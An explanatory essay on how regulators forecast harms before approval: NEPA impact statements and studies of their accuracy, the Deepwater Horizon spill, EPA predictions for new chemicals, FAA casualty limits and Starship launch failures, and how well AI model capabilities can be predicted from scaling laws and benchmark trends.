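Agencies often have to forecast effects that nobody has studied. In 1978, CEQ required them to obtain the missing information if they could do so at reasonable cost. An agency that could not, and still wanted to proceed, had to describe the worst case and estimate its probability.

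Courts took the rule literally, and an agency could not leave out a worst case merely because it was unlikely, as Hunsaker and Lee explain in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). In 1983 a federal appeals court ordered the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the effects of a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, Texas, although the Corps considered such an accident too improbable to study.

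CEQ concluded that the rule encouraged endless speculation, since an analyst can always make a worst case worse by adding another failure. Agencies were spending time on remote possibilities, and CEQ thought these distracted officials and the public from likelier effects. In 1986 it replaced the rule. An agency that could not get essential information now had to:

1. state that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
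2. explain why it mattered to the forecast;
3. summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist; and
4. evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept.

The new rule still covered low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in the Methow Valley case.

The first rule required an agency to speculate more when it had little evidence about a hazard, while the revised rule let it say less, as long as it admitted the gap. CEQ reasonably thought that pure speculation would not help anyone choose between two routes for a road. But the revised rule works best for a known hazard of uncertain size, and gives an agency little reason to search for a hazard that nobody has studied.

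Hunsaker and Lee compared forecasts with actual accidents at a few energy projects. At one of these, an underground oil store at West Hackberry, Louisiana, the Department of Energy had expected fires to be local and to do little beyond releasing smoke and burning some vegetation. In September 1978, oil rose up a well during maintenance and caught fire. One worker died, the fire burned for six days and about 72,000 barrels of oil escaped. Monitoring found lasting damage to marsh plants but none to animals. The department had predicted the type of environmental damage fairly well but had badly underestimated the size of the accident.

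Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had estimated that a large pipe break there would expose the population within 50 miles to a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. Estimates of the actual dose from the accident averaged 1,900 person-rem and ranged from 300 to 3,500. The forecast was roughly the right size, although the NRC had calculated it for a different accident. Hunsaker and Lee chose only projects that had already had an accident, so one can't tell from their cases how often such forecasts fail.

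### When new facts require a new statement

In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, decided on the same day as *Methow Valley*, the Supreme Court considered what an agency must do when it learns something new after publishing its forecast. The Army Corps had built about a third of the Elk Creek Dam in southern Oregon. Opponents pointed to two documents that the Corps had not considered in its impact statement. In one, state biologists suggested that the dam would harm fish more than the Corps expected. The other was a federal soil survey, which implied that the water downstream would be muddier than the Corps had forecast.

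The Court held that an agency must take a "hard look" at information like this, but need not write a new statement every time new information appears, since that would make it impossible to finish a decision. The agency must write a supplemental statement if it still has a major action to take and the new information shows that this action would affect the environment significantly in a way, or to an extent, that it has not already considered. The Corps won because it had asked experts to review both documents and had reasonably concluded that the documents did not change its forecast. Opponents later stopped the dam on other grounds, and in 2008 the Corps cut through the unfinished structure to let salmon pass.

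The first condition severely limits the duty. In 2004 the Court held that a federal land agency did not have to supplement the statement for a land-use plan it had already adopted, because it had no further action to take. Under NEPA, an agency that has issued its last permit for a project can usually leave a mistaken forecast uncorrected. The agency also has no general duty to look for new facts. The Elk Creek documents mattered only because opponents noticed them and could afford to sue, whereas a drug company has to report an unexpected death in a trial within seven days.

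### How accurate the forecasts were

In the Act's first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 statements. Very few people checked whether the forecasts had come true. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher did so for 29 projects in *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making* (1987), and Culhane described the method and results in a paper that Environment Canada published the same year.

The researchers drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 whose projects had gone ahead, including dams, highways, housing, national parks and nuclear facilities. These 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a number for the expected effect, about 11% predicted no effect, and nearly two-thirds described the effect only in words. Only one forecast included a numerical probability.

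The team tried to check 239 of the forecasts using agency records, monitoring data and interviews with 120 people who knew the projects. Culhane sorted the results into four broad groups, with the following outcomes:

| What happened | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The effect was close to the forecast, or the case was complicated but the forecast was basically right | 69 | 29% |
| The forecast was not shown to be wrong, usually because it was too vague | 85 | 36% |
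| The forecast was wrong in part, for example about the size of the effect | 65 | 27% |
| The forecast was plainly wrong, or the agency had missed or badly understated a harm | 20 | 8% |

Of the 85 forecasts in the second group, 64 were there only because they were vague. For an apartment development in St. Paul, Minnesota, for instance, the housing department predicted that local schools would have enough room for the new pupils. Enrolment at the local school had fallen so far that it could have dropped further or nearly doubled without contradicting the forecast.

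The clear errors were often about people's behaviour. The Army Corps deepened a harbour channel near Boston for larger tankers and justified the cost by the savings they would bring. The power station that had received most of the deep-draught ships then closed, and fewer of those ships came. In Virginia, the housing department dismissed any risk to a new suburb from a police firing range, stating that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police hit several houses and yards with stray bullets.

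Agencies forecast best when they controlled the outcome. They mostly carried out the protective measures they had promised, and 22 of the 35 forecasts about such measures were close to what happened. Forecasts about controversial effects were the least accurate, which is a serious weakness because those are the forecasts people most need when they argue about a project.

Culhane deliberately used a double negative to describe the forecasts, calling them "not inaccurate". Few were demonstrably wrong, but only about a third were good enough to use in choosing the best alternative. In interviews, the researchers found only three effects that agencies had not anticipated at all, and only one of these was harmful. They could have missed others, because they relied on what someone had already measured or noticed. They found numerical series of biological data for only nine forecasts, so the results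 would not have included the disappearance of an insect that nobody was counting.

Researchers elsewhere had the same difficulty. In Britain, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could not check 377 of them (44%). Of the 488 they could check, 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly so. The study therefore confirmed only 44% of all the predictions.

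Australian results look worse. Ralf Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found their predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. Buckley's 1991 study put average accuracy at 44%, meaning how close predicted quantities came to actual ones, not the share of forecasts that came true. The figure covers only numerical, testable predictions. Accuracy was lower, about 33%, where the damage exceeded the forecast. A prediction that was off by a factor of two could therefore score badly in Buckley's study, even though a less precise prediction about the same project might have counted as nearly accurate in Britain.

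The percentages from the three countries are therefore not comparable, and none of the samples was large. AASHTO, the association of American state highway departments, proposed further research in *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts* because it knew of little or no information on how accurate the predictions were. After half a century of impact statements, agencies still have no reliable error rate for the forecasts in a new one.

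### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, about 50 miles off Louisiana, killed eleven workers. Oil from BP's Macondo well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A federal court later found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the water.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed and regulated drilling, had considered oil spills several times. In 2007 it published one EIS for its national leasing programme and another for a series of lease sales in the Gulf, and it added a short assessment for the sale where BP would obtain the site. In one review, MMS estimated that a large spill from a platform would not exceed 1,500 barrels. In another, it put the most likely large spill at 4,600 barrels and expected most of the oil to disperse within ten days without reaching land. The spill at BP's site was almost 700 times the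 size of that 4,600-barrel estimate.

By the time BP submitted its plan for the well in 2009, MMS had done all the environmental analysis it intended to do. It approved the plan under a categorical exclusion, as it did for hundreds of Gulf drilling plans a year. The offshore drilling law gave MMS only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time for a fuller review. The FDA also has 30 days to review a first human trial, but a trial starts with a small dose, and an oil company cannot test a high-pressure reservoir by drilling into only a small part of it.

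MMS had reason to know that a much larger spill was possible. In 1979 a blowout at the Ixtoc I well, in the Mexican part of the Gulf, released more than three million barrels over nine months. BP's plan for the Macondo site included a worst-case figure of 162,000 barrels a day, well above the actual flow. BP supplied that figure to satisfy oil-spill rules, but it considered serious damage unlikely because the site was far from shore and BP had equipment to respond. This information was in the agency's files but did not affect the level of environmental review.

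The estimate of 4,600 barrels may have fairly described a typical large spill, but a typical spill is the wrong one to forecast when rare spills do most of the damage. Oliver Houck, a law professor at Tulane University, argued after the disaster that the worst-case rule should never have been repealed. The old rule would probably have made the omission harder to defend. But the 1986 rule also covered improbable catastrophes supported by credible evidence, and Ixtoc I was very good evidence, so MMS could have analysed a blowout of that size under either rule.

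The exclusion made the error harder to catch. MMS had written its spill forecasts for large areas and many wells, then treated them as adequate for a single deep well with its own risks. After the disaster, the Department of the Interior restricted the use of exclusions for deepwater drilling and broke up MMS.

### Does a forecast help if nobody checks it?

In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the best-known criticism of this system, the law professor Bradley Karkkainen argues that agencies have to predict all of a project's effects when they know least about it, and then have no general duty to find out what the effects were. They therefore spend heavily on documents that will survive a lawsuit, but learn little that would improve the next forecast. Many agencies avoid a full statement by promising protective measures that would bring the expected damage below the level that counts as significant,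 and often nobody checks whether those measures work.

Karkkainen wanted agencies to monitor projects after approval and adjust them if the effects were worse than predicted. An agency could then use a simpler initial forecast, because it could correct mistakes later. Canada adopted part of this idea in its 1992 assessment law. According to *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*, follow-up programmes under that law had to consider whether predictions had been accurate and whether protective measures had been effective. Culhane's results support Karkkainen's diagnosis, since agencies often lacked adequate records of their own projects' effects, especially on land, water and wildlife.

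Defenders of the Act reply that much of its benefit comes before an agency publishes anything. An engineer who knows that a road through a wetland will require a long public explanation may move the road. *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* treats the documents as a means to better decisions. Culhane credited the Act with opening agencies' plans to scrutiny even when their forecasts were too vague to test. Karkkainen accepted part of this reply, because an agency that redesigns a project to avoid writing a statement may make the project less harmful.

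This benefit is hard to measure because abandoned routes and rejected designs leave few records. The argument is most convincing for hazards people already recognise, such as damage to a wetland. An official cannot redesign a project to avoid an effect nobody has thought of, so only monitoring, of the two remedies, helps there. But monitoring costs money after the project opens, when the agency has little to gain from discovering that it was wrong.

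### Less time, fewer pages and weaker remedies

Recent reforms have done more to shorten forecasts than to check them. According to a 2020 CEQ report cited by the House Natural Resources Committee (2025), the average EIS ran to more than 600 pages. In 2023 Congress limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish one. It limited shorter assessments to 75 pages and one year. A project's sponsor can now go to court to enforce a deadline (Congressional Research Service, *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*).

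A shorter statement may be just as accurate, since long ones often contain a lot of description and defensive detail. The time limit could reduce accuracy more, because two years may not be enough to observe a fish population through good and bad seasons. Bipartisan Policy Center (2023) describes another provision of the same law, which lets agencies rely on a broad programme review for five years without reviewing it again unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. MMS approved BP's drilling plan only two years after its broad review of the Gulf, so a similar error could easily fall within the five-year period.

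In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what an EIS must cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had written an EIS of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it had not properly considered the extra drilling in Utah or refining on the Gulf coast. The Supreme Court ruled without dissent that the regulator did not have to analyse the effects of these separate projects. Courts must also give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an EIS (Waters 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*).

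CEQ withdrew its government-wide rules at about the same time, effective April 2025. President Trump had ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, according to the Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects*. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The withdrawn rules included the 1986 provision on incomplete information and the written triggers for a supplemental statement. But the Supreme Court's reasoning in Marsh also rested on the Act itself, so agencies still cannot ignore important new facts while they have a decision left to make.

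Congress then reduced what courts can do about a bad statement. The House passed one bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025, by 221 votes to 196, as CSAC's *House Approves Comprehensive NEPA Reform Package* (2025) reported. A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, became law on 3 December 2026. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), it makes three main changes to lawsuits under NEPA:

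1. Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they previously had up to six years.
2. They can sue only over issues that they raised during the public comment period, and must allege direct harm.
3. A court that finds a statement inadequate can only send it back for correction, and the project may proceed in the meantime.

Supporters had evidence that lawsuits caused long delays for little result. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute study of 387 appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. In that study, agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation still delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. The win rate does not measure how many statements agencies had improved because they expected a challenge.

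Opponents fear losing that incentive. Since Calvert Cliffs, an agency that neglected its forecast had risked having a court stop the project. Sankar (2026) argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that the Act would be virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies. In a memo on the bill as introduced, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) considered the 150-day deadline ample time to decide whether to sue, but thought that the loss of any power to cancel a permit would encourage agencies to do the minimum. He also conceded that courts had already become reluctant to stop projects over inadequate statements, since the agency usually reached the same decision again.

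Lawyers at Arnold & Porter concluded that the bill left most remedies under other federal laws in place, and that agencies would probably still need good environmental analysis to defend permits issued under those laws (C2ES Action, 2026). C2ES Action, an advocacy group that supported the bill, commissioned their analysis. Their conclusion is plausible for a project that also threatens, say, a protected river, but other laws offer less protection against a harm that only NEPA requires an agency to consider.

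The new law also restricts how far agencies can change or revoke permits, a protection renewable energy developers wanted after the Trump administration obstructed their projects. Bookbinder warned that an agency might correct its forecast on a court's orders and then be unable to change the permit to match. Arnold & Porter's lawyers read the restriction more narrowly, because the final text exempts court orders and actions taken under "any applicable law or regulation". The NRC's backfit rule also protects projects from late changes, but it explicitly lets the NRC order whatever a plant needs for adequate protection. Courts will have to decide whether the new law's exemptions leave agencies a comparable power over the many kinds of project it covers.

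## How do regulators of new chemicals and rocket launches decide from calculations alone?

When an American company wants to make a new industrial chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often has only the molecule's structure and the company's estimates of how much it will make and who will be exposed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, relies on a calculation of how many people the flight is likely to hurt. By contrast, an agency writing an environmental impact statement can survey the site, and a drug company has animal results before anyone takes the drug.

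### Predicting toxicity from a molecule's structure

Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical, how it will be made, the expected volume and uses, and any test results the company already has. The Act does not generally require the company to test the chemical for toxicity first. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only about 15% of notices included health or safety tests. Such tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

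EPA fills the gap by looking for tested molecules with a similar structure. If a new chemical is an acrylate, for example, reviewers expect it to harm fish because other acrylates do. Reviewers also use computer models to estimate properties such as how easily the chemical dissolves or evaporates, then combine the likely hazard with the likely exposure. In 2005 EPA officials said that only about 20% of notices went on to a detailed review after this screening.

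### How the predictions compared with tests

European law at the time required a basic set of tests, usually including a 28-day animal study, for new chemicals sold in quantities above one tonne a year. EPA and the European Commission could therefore compare American predictions with European test results for 144 chemicals. EPA (1993) gives the results, of which these are the main ones:

| What EPA predicted | Agreement with the tests |
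|---|---:|
| Whether the chemical breaks down easily in the environment | 93% |
| Whether it causes genetic mutations | 87% |
| Short-term toxicity to fish | 82%, within a factor of ten |
| Short-term toxicity to water fleas | 71%, within a factor of ten |
| Solubility in water | 68%, within a factor of ten |
| Vapour pressure | 63%, within a factor of ten |
| Harm from repeated doses | 57%, same level of concern |

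Most of the chemicals were fairly harmless, so EPA's predictions for some effects could match most of the test results while missing many of the dangerous chemicals. For the toxicity of a single swallowed dose, predictions and tests agreed for 85% of the chemicals. But EPA had rated as low concern 18 of the 21 chemicals that Europe classified as harmful or toxic by this measure. EPA did not normally try to predict this effect, which partly excuses the result.

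EPA routinely predicted how harmful repeated doses would be, the effect that matters most to people who work with a chemical every day. It rated 100 chemicals as being of low concern on this measure, and the tests supported that rating for 62 of them. Another 23 were only slightly worse than predicted. The remaining 15 were of moderate or higher concern, and they were half of all the chemicals that the tests placed in that range. EPA underestimated this kind of harm for 29% of the chemicals and overestimated it for 13%.

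EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that their models erred on the side of caution. The 1993 comparison supports this for fish, where EPA overestimated toxicity somewhat more often than it underestimated it, but contradicts it for general health effects. The officials also acknowledged that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use.

One advantage of the predictions was that they covered more kinds of harm than the tests. EPA's reviewers suspected that 66 of the 144 chemicals might cause cancer, birth defects, nerve damage or other effects that the European tests were not designed to detect. The European side called this "a considerable source of disquiet". The comparison could not show how many of these suspicions were correct. Reviewers can also suspect only those effects that a similar molecule has already caused.

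Europe kept its tests because twelve national authorities ran the European system and needed rules they could all apply in the same way. The American predictions depended on a skilled group of experts who had worked together for years at one agency. Any regulator that relies on expert forecasts faces the difficulty that outsiders cannot easily check or repeat the experts' judgements.

Later checks have also had mixed results. In a 2001 study that GAO describes, the chemical company PPG found EPA's models highly accurate for the toxicity of certain polymers to trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for their effect on algae. A newer method exposes human cells to the chemical and estimates a safe dose from the lowest concentration that has any effect. In a comparison covering 448 chemicals, this estimate was lower than the safe dose from animal studies for 89% of them. The method is therefore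 cautious, but it requires making and testing a sample, so it doesn't predict from structure alone.

### Letting production grow with the evidence

If EPA lacks the information to judge a chemical that may be dangerous, it can restrict production until the company supplies test results. It usually negotiates the terms with the company in a consent order. Some orders use volume-triggered testing. An order might let a company make a total of 50 tonnes, but no more until it submits a 90-day animal study. The company can find out whether anyone will buy the chemical before paying for an expensive test, and few people are exposed in the meantime.

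Europe built the same principle into its general rules. The old system required companies to supply more tests as their sales of a chemical grew, and the current one, REACH, adds requirements at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. These steps apply to every company, while an American trigger exists only if EPA sets one during its review.

A company's forecasts of volume and use do not normally bind it. A chemical that EPA reviewed as an ingredient in a sealed industrial process could later go into a household spray. To prevent this, EPA can issue a significant new use rule, which lists uses or production levels that EPA has not assessed. Any company that wants to adopt one of them must file a new notice and wait for another review. The rule also covers companies that have not signed a consent order, which binds only those that sign it. In 2005 GAO found that EPA issued such rules for only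 a small percentage of new chemicals.

EPA has a strong incentive to impose conditions early, because once production has begun without them, it must use its powers over existing chemicals, which have always been harder to exercise. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in use when its reviews began in 1979.

Even a strict order may cover the wrong source of exposure. In 2009 EPA let DuPont make GenX, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, on condition that the company capture 99% of what the process would otherwise release into air and water. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water, which comes from the river downstream of the plant. The plant's new owner, Chemours, said the chemical came from a different production line, which EPA's order did not cover and which had discharged GenX as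 a by-product for decades.

### The positive finding

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency objected, much as a drug trial can begin if the FDA does not respond within 30 days. EPA made a formal finding on only about 20% of notices and dropped the rest from review. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains that, under the Lautenberg Act, the agency must now make a finding on every notice before production can start. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If EPA finds that the chemical is or may be dangerous, or lacks the information to decide, it must impose restrictions.

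The change shifted the burden of missing information from the public to the company, but it neither created a general duty to test nor made the predictions more accurate. It also increased EPA's work about fivefold. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) cites an earlier finding that EPA typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. Companies now wait for EPA to finish, even when their chemicals are harmless.

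A formal finding also gives opponents a decision to challenge. In August 2026 two organisations asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026). The same month, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

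### How many casualties a launch may be expected to cause

The FAA limits the average number of casualties a launch is expected to cause. eCFR's *Safety criteria* sets the limit for the public at 1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. Since 2016, the FAA has required companies to include the risks from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects in this total. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch sites have separate limits. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

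The calculation for debris is, in its simplest form:

expected casualties = chance of failure × area in which debris would hurt someone × people per unit of area

Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of breaking up over a certain region, and its debris would hurt anyone within a total area of 0.002 square kilometres. If ten people live on each square kilometre, the expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 0.002 × 10 = 0.001, ten times the limit. Over a stretch of sea with one person per 100 square kilometres, the expected number is 0.000001, a hundredth of the limit. Analysts repeat this calculation for each part of the flight and each way the rocket could fail, then add up the results.

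The chance of failure is the hardest of these numbers to estimate for a new rocket. But the flight over the sea in this example would easily meet the limit even if the true chance were 50%.

An average also doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a likelier but smaller accident. A one-in-a-million chance of hurting 100 people gives the same figure as a one-in-10,000 chance of hurting one. The FAA therefore has a second test that assumes the failure has happened. If expected casualties would then exceed 0.001, the company must normally be able to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket, unless the rocket has proved reliable enough. Above 0.01, the abort system must meet a stricter standard. In the example, a break-up over land would cause 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 expected casualties, so the company would need the stricter system however reliable it believed its rocket to be.

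After every flight, a launch company must compare the data with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. A company that has to analyse flight hazards in detail must also have a method for finding new ones throughout the life of the vehicle.

### Starship's first flight

SpaceX's Starship is the largest rocket ever flown, with 33 engines on its first stage. Before the full rocket's first flight, from Boca Chica, Texas, SpaceX fired 31 of those engines together on the launch pad at about half their thrust. The pad's concrete survived, and SpaceX's engineers concluded that it would survive one launch at full power. They were already building a water-cooled steel plate to protect the concrete, but decided to launch before it was ready. The environmental review had predicted that debris from an accident at the site would land within about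 700 acres, or roughly three-quarters of a mile from the pad.

On 20 April 2023 the engines broke through the concrete beneath the rocket and dug a crater. The US Fish and Wildlife Service reported that large pieces of concrete and metal flew thousands of feet. Debris covered about 385 acres, less than the review had allowed for, but a cloud of pulverised concrete dropped material up to 6.5 miles away. A fire burned 3.5 acres of a state park. Nobody was hurt, because the authorities had closed the area.

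A second failure was potentially more dangerous. Leaking propellant caught fire and the rocket lost steering. The automatic abort system set off its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The delay did no harm because Starship was high over the Gulf of Mexico, but a company that relies on aborts to meet the casualty limit assumes that the rocket will break up promptly, before it can reach anyone.

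SpaceX led the investigation and the FAA supervised it, as is usual after a launch accident. The company knows the rocket best, though it also wants to fly again soon. The FAA closed the investigation in September 2023 with 63 corrective actions, including redesigning the pad, preventing leaks and fires, and testing the abort system further. Before it could launch again, SpaceX had to complete the actions that applied to the next flight and get a modified licence. On the second flight, that November, SpaceX lost both stages, but the pad held and the abort system destroyed the upper stage promptly.

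### The break-ups of 2025

On 16 January 2025 the upper stage of the seventh Starship broke up near the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Atlantic. Controllers diverted aircraft or held them clear of the falling debris, and the FAA confirmed one report of minor damage to a car. SpaceX traced the loss to vibrations several times stronger than in ground tests, which had probably caused propellant to leak and catch fire. The company made 11 corrections, and the FAA allowed another launch while the investigation was still open.

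The next upper stage broke up on 6 March, at a similar point in the flight, and the debris disrupted about 240 airline flights. SpaceX blamed a different fault, in an engine. If that is right, the corrections may have worked and still left the public exposed to much the same danger. The FAA had good reason to check that SpaceX had fixed the known fault, but a rocket that has just failed in an unexpected way is also more likely to have other undiscovered faults.

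Before the ninth flight, in May 2025, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the area closed to aircraft, from 885 to about 1,600 nautical miles. The closure now covered airspace over the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos. The FAA also required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours for air traffic. It based the larger area on an updated safety analysis and on SpaceX's plan to reuse a first stage. It did not have to change its limit on risk to aircraft, a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by dangerous debris, because a higher estimated chance of failure is enough to require a larger closure. The upper stage got past the point where the previous two had failed, but later lost control and broke up over the Indian Ocean, inside the hazard area.

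### Why regulators could tolerate the errors

For new chemicals, the main protection is that only a small amount is made at first. This works when harm grows with the amount released and stops when production stops. It works badly for PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes GenX, because they remain in water and soil after a company stops making them, and small releases can build up. In 2024 the EPA made new PFAS ineligible for the exemptions that allow a shorter review of chemicals that are made in small quantities or released in small amounts.

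EPA also learns of its mistakes slowly, because most people who fall ill after years of low exposure will never connect the illness with a particular chemical. A wrong prediction may go unnoticed until many factories and products depend on the chemical. A rocket failure is obvious within minutes, and the company has usually recorded enough data to find the cause. The FAA can then ground the rocket without having to show that the next flight would hurt anyone.

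Starship's early errors were tolerable mostly because few people were underneath. The FAA did not need an accurate forecast of the first flight as long as the closed beach and empty water were large enough to contain a failure. That protection weakened in 2025, when the upper stages failed much farther along their flight path, near inhabited islands and busy air routes. The FAA restored some of it by closing more airspace, which shifted part of the burden of SpaceX's uncertainty to airlines and their passengers.

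## How well can an AI model's capabilities be predicted before training?

AI developers can predict a new model's pretraining loss quite accurately using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs. Predictions of benchmark scores are less reliable, and nobody has shown that they can predict before training which dangerous things a model will be able to do in real use. AI developers have no theory as good as the physics that lets the FAA calculate where a failed rocket's debris would land.

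### From compute to loss

During pretraining, a model guesses the next token (a word or part of one) over and over in a huge amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it guesses. As developers use more compute, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

loss = floor + a × compute<sup>−b</sup>

In the formula loss = floor + a / compute^b, the floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no text is completely predictable. Engineers estimate the floor, a and b from small training runs. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and the rest of the loss halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, which makes b about 0.15. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gives estimates close to these.

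| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.1 | 1.8 |

A developer that had completed only the three smaller runs could fit the curve and predict a loss of 1.8 for the largest. The prediction assumes the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, training method and kind of data. If researchers find a better recipe, they have to run new small experiments and fit a new curve.

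### GPT-4 and the abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its early results, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

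The engineers also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Most of these forecasts were good too, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. But the engineers fitted their curve only to problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. If a small model never solves a problem, its score is zero, which gives no information about how much larger a model would have to be to succeed.

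In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that were hard to predict from smaller models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near zero or no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed these jumps to the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. In one large collection of tasks, they found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave proper credit for near misses.

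A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict that an ability will emerge by using a finer-grained score. But the damage a model can do may still rise suddenly, even if its skill at each step improves smoothly, because an attacker who needs ten steps in a row to work gains nothing from completing nine.

### How often benchmark scores follow a regular curve

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score by predicting the model's loss, then using earlier models to estimate what score goes with that loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho tested how often the relationship between loss and score is regular enough to use. They reanalysed data from an earlier study of models of different sizes on 46 tasks. Performance improved regularly enough to forecast on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others it got worse with scale, moved up and down, jumped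 suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The choice of text for measuring the loss could also change which of two training datasets looked better.

The models were small by current standards, and a large developer has much more data about its own models. The figure also doesn't mean that 61% of benchmark forecasts fail. The researchers who produced the original data predicted the average error across a group of tasks well, because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out. But a regulator worried about bioweapons or hacking has to know about particular abilities, which an average could hide.

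Trends in averages can also change. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score among ordinary models rose by about 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it rose by 14 points a year after September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. Extending the older trend for two years would have given a best score of about 142, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

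*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. In Epoch AI's comparison of four measures, one showed no acceleration. That measure allows models only five attempts at writing working code and gives them no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Knowing what a developer plans to train a model for, as well as how large the run will be, therefore helps in forecasting the model's scores.

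### Forecasting what agents will do

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended past trends to predict that the best agents would fix 87% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was fairly good for a year ahead. But it was a forecast for the best agent from any company, and a permit for a training run would need one for the specific model being trained.

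METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that they complete half the time. METR predicted that this horizon would double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares the prediction with four later models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and finds that each reached its predicted horizon one to three months early. At that rate of doubling, a model three months early has a horizon about a third longer than predicted.

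The time horizons themselves are less certain than their trend. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A forecaster might predict the trend well and still be wrong about whether a model can complete a two-hour task or a five-hour one.

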